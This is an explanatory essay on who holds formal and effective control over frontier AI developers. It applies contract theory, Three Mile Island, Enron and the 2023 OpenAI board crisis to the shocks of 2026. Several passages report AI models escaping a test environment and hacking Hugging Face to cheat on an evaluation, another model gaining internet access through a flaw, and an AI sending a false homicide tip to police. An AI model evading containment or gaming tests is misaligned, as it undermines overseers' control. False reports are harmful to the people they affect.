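# Shifts in control over frontier AI developers after capability advances and serious incidents

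## Who can direct or stop an AI company, and what counts as a shock

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta; and SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. Control over such a company is the ability to decide or veto what it trains, releases or promises.

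On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI used its legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, Altman was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) concludes from this episode that the bodies meant to oversee AI companies may be weaker than they look. AI models have since become more capable, including in dangerous ways. During 2026, AI systems broke out of a test and into another company's computers, developers suspended their own training, and the US government punished one developer and then invited six companies to police themselves. Such shocks might shift control over AI companies, or they might only reveal who already had it.

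### The people and institutions around a developer

Founders and chief executives make most decisions by default. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published procedure for judging dangerous capabilities, an internal group recommends safeguards, and Altman or a designated alternate decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

Boards oversee the executives, and at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most unusual structures, another body has power over or alongside the board. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public purpose. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety and can halt a release. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit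 Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects four of the seven directors. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) reported that the company's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through an entity they jointly own.

The investors who fund AI companies overlap with the few large firms that supply their chips and data centres. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money towards the cost, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Google, a direct competitor, invested about $10 billion at the same time and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more if certain conditions are met. When such a company goes along with a decision by Anthropic's management, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is acting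 as a lender, shareholder or hardware supplier.

Employees build the models and often own shares. Outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, test models and sometimes examine how a developer works. Governments can do anything from buying a model to banning it, and different parts of government get involved. California's attorney general negotiated the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, and the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic in 2026. Courts settle some of these disputes and decline to settle others. A federal jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission because he had sued too late.

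### Six powers

The question of who controls OpenAI is too broad to answer, because the people who can dismiss Altman are different from those who can refuse to work for him. Control is easier to trace when divided into six powers.

1. *To appoint and dismiss leaders.* This power follows the right to choose directors. The OpenAI Foundation may appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. At Anthropic the trust chooses four, and the founders' votes in effect settle the other three seats.

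2. *To approve or halt training and release.* Training a model and selling it are separate decisions, and between them lies internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. A veto over release alone leaves the other two untouched. This matters more as the strongest models stay indoors for longer: Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a widening gap between what the models can do and what people can control. In a reply that appears in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI*, an Anthropic spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Who has the last word on a release at Anthropic is unclear from its prospectus. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to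 defer to the board.

3. *To withhold labour, money or computing power.* Nobody needs a seat on a board for this. Staff can leave, investors can decline to invest and suppliers can stop supplying, within the limits of their contracts. Developers can do the same to their customers. OpenAI told SpaceX in August 2026 that it meant to cut off a coding tool SpaceX had acquired, and by December it had changed its mind, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

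4. *To inspect.* An inspector decides nothing, so inspection may look out of place in a list of powers of control. It belongs there because a board or an agency that cannot find out what a model does has little use for its right to stop it. The newest form is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer. OpenAI signed up four in November 2026, though on terms that, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, complains, fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

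5. *To prohibit by law.* US federal law gives this power little purchase on AI models as such. A presidential order of June 2026 set up government scrutiny of frontier models before release on a voluntary basis, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September, is a page of voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board review. The companies have since agreed target dates for parts of it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Governments can also reach a developer through powers created for other purposes. The United States designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use, and a federal court in California found the designation to be unlawful retaliation on 27 August, a date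 recorded in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

6. *To rewrite safety commitments.* A safety commitment is a developer's published promise to test, secure, limit or withhold models under stated conditions. The developer that wrote it can usually change it, and may make it stricter as well as looser. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not think such promises are enough. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he wants a federal law under which a regulator could block the release of a model it finds too dangerous, which would take part of this power away from companies including his own.

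One episode can involve several powers. In 2023, OpenAI's directors used their power to dismiss the CEO, and employees and investors responded by drawing on their power to withhold labor and money.

### Formal and effective control

The directors lost that contest even though they held the better legal position. This fits a distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over decisions.

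One of their examples is a thesis jury. External examiners have the right to reject a thesis, but if they take no interest until they receive the finished document, they usually have to accept it because they no longer have time to form their own view. The examiners had the right to decide throughout, but the student and supervisor had made the real choices months earlier.

The model behind the example has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who proposes projects, such as a board and its management. The principal learns what the possible projects are worth with probability $E$, and the agent does with probability $e$. A principal who knows picks the project she likes best. A principal who does not know accepts the agent's proposal, because the agent's interests overlap somewhat with hers and choosing without information could turn out very badly. The agent therefore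 decides with probability $(1-E)e$. For illustration, if a board understands one proposal in five and management understands nine in ten, the board has the formal right to decide every case but actually decides 20% of them. Management decides 72%, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to go ahead.

What this costs the board depends on how far the two sides want the same thing. Aghion and Tirole write the principal's expected payoff as

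$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

where $B$ is the value to her of her favourite project, $\alpha$ (above 0 and at most 1) is the share of that value she can expect from the agent's favourite, and $g_P(E)$ is the cost of informing herself. With $\alpha$ close to 1, rubber-stamping is nearly harmless. With $\alpha$ close to 0 she gets almost nothing whenever she has not done her homework.

This explains an ill-informed board well, but it is less helpful for explaining OpenAI's, whose directors made up their minds and acted. In Aghion and Tirole's basic model, a principal who knows what she wants always gets it, and nobody resigns in protest. They cover quitting in a variant where the principal's choice can hurt the agent badly. An older definition they quote from Herbert Simon helps explain the OpenAI case. Simon held that a worker accepts a boss's decisions only if they fall within an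 "area of acceptance", and for much of OpenAI's staff, the dismissal of Altman fell outside it.

Formal control is granted by law, charter or contract. Effective control is the ability to get a decision carried out when others resist it. An actor can have one without the other. OpenAI's employees, for example, had some effective control over who ran the company but no formal say in it.

Effective control is hard to observe until somebody resists it. A committee that has never blocked a release may have shaped every release in private, or it may have received the papers too late to influence any decision, and the public record would look the same either way. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know" how well such a company is governed, since the law requires it to publish so little. Open conflicts are the best evidence available, but they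 are rare and probably atypical.

### Capability shocks and incident shocks

A capability shock is a sudden advance in what a model can do that changes how outsiders judge its developer. The clearest case of 2026 came in April, when Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. This definition excludes trends, even alarming ones, such as METR's conclusion in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice their earlier rate, because a trend has no single date that separates before from after.

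An incident shock is a harmful or unauthorised event that involves a developer's systems and becomes known outside the team concerned. For example, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the police in Philadelphia. The definition requires that the event become known because people outside the team have no reason to act on an accident they haven't heard about.

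A capability advance can be hard to distinguish from a serious incident when a model escapes its limits during a test. OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had done this in July 2026, leaving their test environment and hacking into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. The event could count as an advance because of what the models were able to do, or as an incident because OpenAI failed to contain them.

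The July escape counts as both a capability shock and an incident shock. If the models had carried out the same attack on a dummy target inside the test environment, no outsider would have been harmed, but anyone who read the results would have learned just as much about the models' skill. An escape by a weak model through a security gap someone had left open would still have been a real failure, but it would have revealed little about capability.

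OpenAI's next escape, in September, depended more on a security mistake. A research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). However, Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) describes experimental models exploiting a flaw in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system, which takes some competence.

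The label matters because evidence of a new skill is a reason to limit who may use the model, while evidence of failed containment is a reason to stop and repair the containment. For a mixed event, the best guide is the reason an actor gives when it uses one of the six powers, which can be self-serving but is at least on the record. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after the July escape, which is a response to failed containment.

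Mixed events are also hard to date. According to OpenAI's August 2026 account, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The shock therefore began for Hugging Face several days before anyone at OpenAI had a decision to make about it.

### The before-and-after test

We can establish whether a shock moved a given power by asking who could use that power before and after the shock, whether anyone used it, and whether the change lasted.

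The September escape shows why all four are necessary. OpenAI's management halted training for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, but it had the power to halt training both before and after the escape. A reader who asked only whether anyone had acted would record a shift in control that never happened. The same reader could also miss a real shift, because someone can gain a legal right and never use it.

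A change in control counts as lasting if it persists after the alarm that produced it has faded. A charter, a statute or a contract that no single party can cancel is good evidence of this. A later dispute in which the new holder of control prevails over opposition is stronger evidence. Only the OpenAI dispute of 2023 is old enough to judge with much confidence. Some of the other changes were a few weeks old in December 2026, and for those "lasted" means only that nobody had yet reversed them.

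A change that follows a shock does not always result from it. An independent review found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not worry about AI safety, so the industry's best-known struggle for control followed neither kind of shock. Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to delay pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, is another such case if Amodei's account is true. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he writes that no safety or security incident lay behind the delay. Anthropic's stock-market listing also makes cause and effect harder to separate, because it redistributed votes in the same months as the incidents. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential filing on 1 June, weeks before the escape at OpenAI, so the escape cannot explain the decision to prepare a listing,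 though it may have affected the terms.

### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Episode | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman | Stokel-Walker |
| 21 November 2023 | Altman returns as chief executive | Stokel-Walker |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control | Stokel-Walker |
| February 2026 | Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon break down; the US government then designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk | NPR |
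| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos | NPR |
| June 2026 | The US president orders voluntary government review of frontier models before release | Crowell & Moring |
| 9 June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with added safeguards, for general use | NPR |
| July 2026 | OpenAI models escape a test environment and attack Hugging Face | IBTimes UK |
| 18 August 2026 | News breaks that OpenAI has paused frontier training | Heath |
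| August 2026 | OpenAI tells SpaceX it intends to end the coding tool Cursor's access to its models | Reuters |
| 27 August 2026 | A federal court finds Anthropic's supply-chain designation unlawful | AllMind |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei calls for pacing AI development; Altman promises embedded evaluators | UA.News; thezvi |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation's board | Stokel-Walker |
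| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after a research model gains internet access | Reuters; Radar Digital |
| 29 September 2026 | Six technology companies sign the White House Accord | Crowell & Moring |
| 1 October 2026 | OpenAI resumes training | Radar Digital |
| 4 October 2026 | The US president announces a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force | Crowell & Moring |
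| By 20 October 2026 | The task force tells AI companies that reporting security incidents is "not optional" | VandeHei and Allen |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files its public prospectus | Wise |
| 16 November 2026 | OpenAI signs agreements with four outside assessors | thezvi |
| 19 November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq | NPR |
| 24 November 2026 | Axios publishes warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI employees about unreleased models | Mills |
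| 30 November 2026 | Amodei discloses a delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next pretraining run and proposes federal legislation | UA.News |
| 2 December 2026 | OpenAI agrees to keep supplying models to SpaceX's coding tool, now called Grok Build | Reuters |
| 3 December 2026 | US officials and the Accord's signatories set target dates for audits and board review | CNA |

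## Why a shock might move control: theory and two earlier industries

A shock usually raises questions that nobody settled in advance. When a model breaks into another company's computers during testing, somebody has to decide whether to stop training and whom to tell, and the contracts, charters and laws that govern the developer are unlikely to specify who. Economists have studied who gets to decide whatever a contract leaves open, and whether that right should change hands when things go wrong. Political scientists have studied when a disaster leads a government to take rights it did not have before. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, which came to light in 2001 and 2002, offer a check on their answers.

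### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not cover every situation that could arise. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which are all the others. Suppose a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book and then sees a chance to sell more. The contract does not mention a second print run, so the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one. Grossman and Hart define owning the press as holding these residual rights.

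*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract with it. Ten years later, the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention ash. The mine can supply the dirtier coal, which is cheaper to produce, and demand a high price for switching. The power plant could have prevented this by buying the mine at the start, but then the mine's manager would have had less reason to look for better ways of working. As an employee, she would need permission to try them and might have to share the gains.

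Grossman and Hart add that the new owner cannot commit to intervening only when it would help, because residual rights are those that nobody could specify in advance. A government that took a general power to intervene in AI companies would face the same difficulty. It could promise to use the power only in real emergencies, but it would struggle to define a real emergency in advance.

Control over an asset can also bring control over people, because those who need the asset for their work have reason to serve whoever can exclude them from it. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership as this right to exclude, and give the example of a chef on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one rich customer and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef has to split the 240 with both the skipper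 and the customer. He would get only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 with the customer alone and gets 120, which covers the cost.

AI researchers need chips and models to do their work, which gives the owner of those assets power over them. That power is weak if the researchers are hard to replace. Hart notes that buying a coal mine would achieve little if its manager were indispensable, because she could demand a huge raise for following the new owner's orders. OpenAI's directors had a similar problem in 2023, because they could not easily have replaced the staff who objected to Altman's dismissal.

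### Control that changes hands in bad times

A contract that cannot list future decisions can still specify who will make them, and can make that choice depend on events. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) studies a wealthy investor and an entrepreneur with no money. The investor cares only about financial returns, while the entrepreneur also cares about private benefits, such as the satisfaction of running the company.

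Hart (2001), in *Financial Contracting*, illustrates the conflict with an example. An entrepreneur owns 10% of a project's cash flow and gets a private benefit worth $100 from keeping it going. If closing the project would save $200, closing is better overall, but the entrepreneur would keep it going because he would gain only $20 and lose the $100. If closing would save only $80, keeping it going is better overall, but the investor would close it because she puts no value on his private benefit. Aghion and Bolton's solution, which holds under certain assumptions, is to give the investor control in the events where money matters more than the private benefit, and the entrepreneur control in the others. That often means the investor takes over when the company does badly, since the entrepreneur may keep a failing business going.

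Real venture capital contracts look rather like this. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg examined 213 investments in 119 companies, and Hart reports that control often depended on performance measures. Investors might gain control of the board if earnings fell below a set level, and they gave up most of their control rights if the company did very well. Control could shift without anyone breaking a promise. An equivalent for AI would be a rule that moved release decisions to an outside body once a model passed a danger threshold, whether or not the developer had breached a safety commitment.

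In principle, control could also pass to the investor in good times. Hart imagines a start-up so successful that its founder is no longer the best person to run it. Kaplan and Strömberg did not find contracts that transfer control in this way. Hart suggests this is because founders would not work hard for a success that made them lose their jobs, and might even disguise a good result as a bad one. Any rule that relies on a capability shock has a similar problem, because a developer that expected to lose control whenever its models proved dangerously capable would have a reason to test them less thoroughly.

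In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) recalls that he and Aghion first built their theory on a difference of opinion: founders were more optimistic than financiers about risky investments. In that version, founders try hardest to keep control where the two sides disagree most. Bolton and Aghion switched to private benefits because their colleagues found the first version too unorthodox. The first version may fit AI better, though, since much of the argument between developers and their critics is about how dangerous the models are.

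### A worked example: who declares the shock?

In this example, a developer has a model ready to release, and the developer and the public cannot pay each other to change a decision. The figures are invented. Holding the model back gives both sides a payoff of zero.

| Event | Company's gain from release | Public's loss from release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm times (probability 0.8) | 10 | 1 | 9 |
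| After a shock (probability 0.2) | 10 | 30 | −20 |

A company that ignores the public's losses always releases. A public authority that ignores the company's gains never does, because a release costs the public something even in calm times. If control passes from the company to the public when a shock occurs, the model comes out in calm times and stays in after a shock. The expected totals are:

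$$\text{Company control: } 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 3.2$$

$$\text{Public control: } 0$$

$$\text{Control that switches on the shock: } 0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 0 = 7.2$$

Switching is by far the best arrangement, provided everybody knows when a shock has occurred. If the company conceals half the shocks, however, it keeps control in those cases and releases a model whose harm exceeds its benefit by 20. These are a tenth of all cases, so the expected total falls to $7.2 - 0.1 \times 20 = 5.2$.

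The public authority can undermine the rule as well, by declaring shocks that have not happened. If the company conceals a share $h$ of real shocks, and the authority wrongly declares a shock in a share $f$ of calm periods, the expected total is

$$7.2(1-f) - 4h.$$

If only the company could declare a shock, it would never do so, so $h = 1$ and the total is 3.2, the same as without the rule. If only the authority could declare one, it would always do so, so $f = 1$ and the total is 0. In this example, the right to declare the shock is therefore as valuable as the right to decide on the release. The rule works as intended only if a third party with no stake in the answer declares the shock, or if both sides can see the trigger.

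Side payments would change this, because after a shock the public could pay the company between 10 and 30 to hold the model back, and both would be better off. In Hart's version such bargains can fail because the entrepreneur has no money to offer. With AI they are more likely to fail on the public's side, because millions of people cannot easily organise a payment and may not know there is anything to pay for. Paying companies to hold back dangerous models would also encourage them to build more of them.

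Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a deeper objection to theories of this kind. They argued that even if a court cannot observe what happened, a well-designed mechanism can get the parties to reveal it, so contracts need not be as incomplete as the theories assume. VoxEU credits this objection with turning Hart away from residual control rights in his later work. The objection has less force for AI models because the mechanism, as Bolton describes it, works when both contracting parties have observed the event, and the developer may be the only one who has.

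The example also shows why a company might refuse such a rule. The company expects to gain 10 if it keeps control throughout, but only 8 if control switches. An entrepreneur accepts that loss because he needs the investor's money. The public usually hasn't funded an AI developer or signed a contract with one, so if it gains control after a shock, it will probably do so through politics.

### How a crisis could enlarge public control

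The political argument combines the work of several authors, and it has five premises.

1. *Somebody has already drafted a proposal for more public control.* In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policy* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely separate streams: problems competing for attention, policies that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the strongest proposals are already thought through and easy to implement.

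2. *A shock gets the attention of officials and the public at the same time.* Thomas Birkland calls this a focusing event. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. By his definition the event must be sudden and fairly rare, must do harm or reveal the possibility of harm, and must become known to policymakers and the public almost simultaneously.

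3. *A policy window opens.* For a short time the problem, the proposal and the political will coincide, and advocates can get their idea onto a crowded agenda.

4. *The government acts before the window closes.* The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, for example, broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

5. *The government keeps much of what it took.* The economic historian Robert Higgs, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), called this a ratchet. He argued that the American government grew during the world wars and the Depression, and shrank afterwards, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. Officials and beneficiaries defended the new powers, courts had approved them, and the public had got used to them.

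Each premise can fail. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, note that many disasters lead to little action, and that nobody can tell beforehand which ones will lead to more. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because the opposing sides promote many rival accounts of the problem. Research they cite also suggests that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for policy change, and that experience from several events is more likely to do so. A new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters just give existing programmes more money.

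AI incidents fit Birkland's definition awkwardly because, unlike an oil spill, they may not be visible to everyone at once. A developer may know that a model has escaped from a test days or weeks before anyone else does, which gives it time to investigate and prepare its account. Gradual improvement in AI does not fit the definition either, but DeLeo and colleagues find that statistical warnings can have much the same effect as a disaster when they accumulate quickly, as they did in the 2014 Ebola epidemic.

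The firm still knows more than officials do after the news is out. Aghion and Tirole list urgency among the things that shift real authority to a better-informed subordinate. A crisis therefore gives officials a reason to take control while making them more dependent on the company's engineers. Dessein, in *Information and Control in Ventures and Alliances*, reaches a similar result for investors. In his model, the less an investor knows compared with the entrepreneur, the more formal control the investor receives and the less she interferes.

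Anthony Downs also challenged the premise that the government keeps its gains. He argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem follows an issue-attention cycle. People discover the problem with alarm and demand a solution, then realise what a solution would require and gradually lose interest. A company that expects this can wait for interest to fade. But Downs also observed that institutions set up during the alarm tend to outlive it, so he and Higgs disagree less than they first appear to. Neither settles whether those institutions can still enforce their decisions once few people are paying attention.

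### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted, but little radiation got out.

A similar valve had already stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they found the fault in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed both reactors, warned in an internal memo that other operators could make the same mistake, but the warning did not reach the staff at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse incident was a concealed shock like the one in the worked example, although it seems to have stayed hidden more through muddle than intent.

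Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry chaired by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Congress gave it the power to compel testimony. In its October 1979 report, the commission blamed the attitudes and organisation of both the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and proposed replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter instead kept the five-member structure, replaced the chairman, and in 1980 gave the chair more authority.

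The NRC gained more control than this modest reorganisation suggests, chiefly because it already had the power to license reactors. It stopped issuing new operating licences for some months, then required plants to make a long list of changes. It had begun placing resident inspectors at plants before the accident, and it now extended that programme to every site and kept it in place. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which was shut down for refuelling at the time of the accident, could not restart until October 1985.

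State and local governments gained something close to a veto over nuclear plants, then lost part of it. In 1980 the NRC made adequate emergency plans for the surrounding area a condition of an operating licence. Suffolk County, New York, concluded in 1983 that people could not safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in planning. The plant never entered commercial operation. In 1987 the NRC began letting utilities submit their own plans where local governments would not cooperate, and in 1990 the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire got its licence despite opposition from neighbouring Massachusetts.

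The utilities, meanwhile, founded their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, nine months after the accident. INPO sends teams to examine each plant and grades it. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other utilities learn them, and the industry's insurer has used them in setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees attributes the utilities' cooperation to a shared fear that one more accident anywhere could shut all of them down.

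INPO's inspectors had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter to the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO plainly had some effective control by then, but it got results at Peach Bottom only after the NRC had used a power that INPO lacked.

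### Enron and WorldCom

Enron, an energy trading company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000, so it risked losing a lot of income if it displeased the managers whose figures it was checking.

Reform was slow at first. The House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002, while a stricter one moved slowly through the Senate. On 25 June the telecoms company WorldCom announced that it had misreported about $3.8 billion of expenses. Three weeks later the Senate passed the stricter bill with no votes against it, and President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July, 35 days after the announcement. This is much like the policy window Kingdon describes, although it opened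 fully only after a second scandal.

Congress could move that fast because it already had proposals to draw on. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argued in 2005 that it adopted corporate governance ideas that had circulated for years, despite weak evidence that they worked. If she is right, the content of a law passed during a policy window depends heavily on who had a draft ready.

The Act gave audit committees, made up of directors independent of management, the right to appoint, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor, whom managers had often chosen in practice. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline audit firms, which had largely policed themselves. Employees gained a confidential way to report doubts about the accounts and some protection from retaliation. Chief executives gained no new rights and now had to certify the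 accounts personally.

The Act ended auditors' self-regulation and barred them from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit. It also gave them profitable new work by requiring them to report on those companies' internal financial controls.

Most of these changes have lasted, though companies complained about the cost of the reports on internal controls and won some relief. Congress permanently exempted the smallest listed companies in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed ones for up to five years. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the law protected PCAOB members too strongly from dismissal, but it left the board in place. In 2025 the House voted to fold the PCAOB into the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision failed in the Senate.

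Both cases support the ratchet more than the attention cycle. Public interest in reactor valves and audit committees faded long ago, but INPO, the resident inspectors and the PCAOB were still operating more than two decades after the shocks that created or strengthened them. However, outsiders mostly gained the right to inspect, while utilities and managers kept running their reactors and companies. Local governments gained something closer to a veto over evacuation plans, but the regulator later weakened it.

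Something changed in both cases, so they can't show how often shocks lead to change. Both industries also had the advantage of a regulator with existing authority. The NRC could already close a reactor in 1979, and the Securities and Exchange Commission already supervised listed companies in 2001. No American agency had comparable authority over frontier models when the shocks of 2026 occurred.

### Predictions for the AI episodes

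The theories and the two older cases lead to six predictions about frontier developers.

- Control should move further when somebody outside the company can establish that a shock has occurred. If the developer alone decides what counts as an incident and when to announce it, most decisions should stay where they were. A large transfer of control after an event that only the developer could observe would count against this.

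- The fastest gains should go to people who already hold a usable right or have a proposal ready. A government without a licensing law would have to borrow powers from other fields or ask for voluntary cooperation, and new statutes should take longer unless several shocks come close together.

- Outsiders should gain rights to inspect sooner than rights to stop a model, and should keep them for longer.

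- Where the gap in knowledge between a developer and its overseers is widest, the overseers should receive impressive formal rights and seldom use them against the developer's wishes.

- A capability shock should have more mixed effects than an incident shock. It gives outsiders a reason to want control, but it also makes the developer and its staff more valuable to customers, investors and governments, and therefore harder to overrule. An incident gives outsiders a similar reason to step in without improving the developer's bargaining position in the same way.

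- Voluntary arrangements, the White House Accord among them, should weaken as attention fades unless somebody can punish a company that ignores them. INPO had the NRC and the industry's insurer behind it, and a similar body for AI without either would be a harder test of whether self-regulation can last.

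## OpenAI's nonprofit board: the legal power to dismiss and to halt

OpenAI's directors already had formal control over the company's chief executive and did not need a shock to gain it. From 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, which warned investors that it would be wise to view their money in the spirit of a donation. No shareholder could vote out the nonprofit's directors. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but failed to keep him out. Two years later the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated a new structure that spelled out the nonprofit's powers, including a right to halt the release of a model. The incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of that structure.

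### The dismissal and the return

Few people dispute that a nonprofit's board may dismiss its chief executive. David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty, and that a board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission, according to Piedmont Exedra. Finding a majority to dismiss Altman was harder. After three members left in 2023, the board consisted of Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever later said under oath that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

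On Friday 17 November, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that the board had fired him. The directors announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his post as chairman and resigned the same day.

Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed for Altman's return. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. According to California Insider, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified in 2026 that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left with them. He said he had hoped to prevent the collapse of OpenAI and of Microsoft's investment in it.

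More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

Late on 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce. The departing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman regained his only in March 2024, after an outside investigation.

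### Why the directors lost

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat credible and removed a reason for the directors to let OpenAI collapse. A board with a duty only to its mission might have accepted a collapse to stop work it distrusted. But the same people would have continued that work at Microsoft, which already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to much of its technology, and the nonprofit would have had no say there. Some employees had worried about Microsoft's position for years. Hao reports that members of Dario Amodei's team, then still at OpenAI, thought the 2019 investment deal had given Microsoft more access to the technology than Altman had led them to expect.

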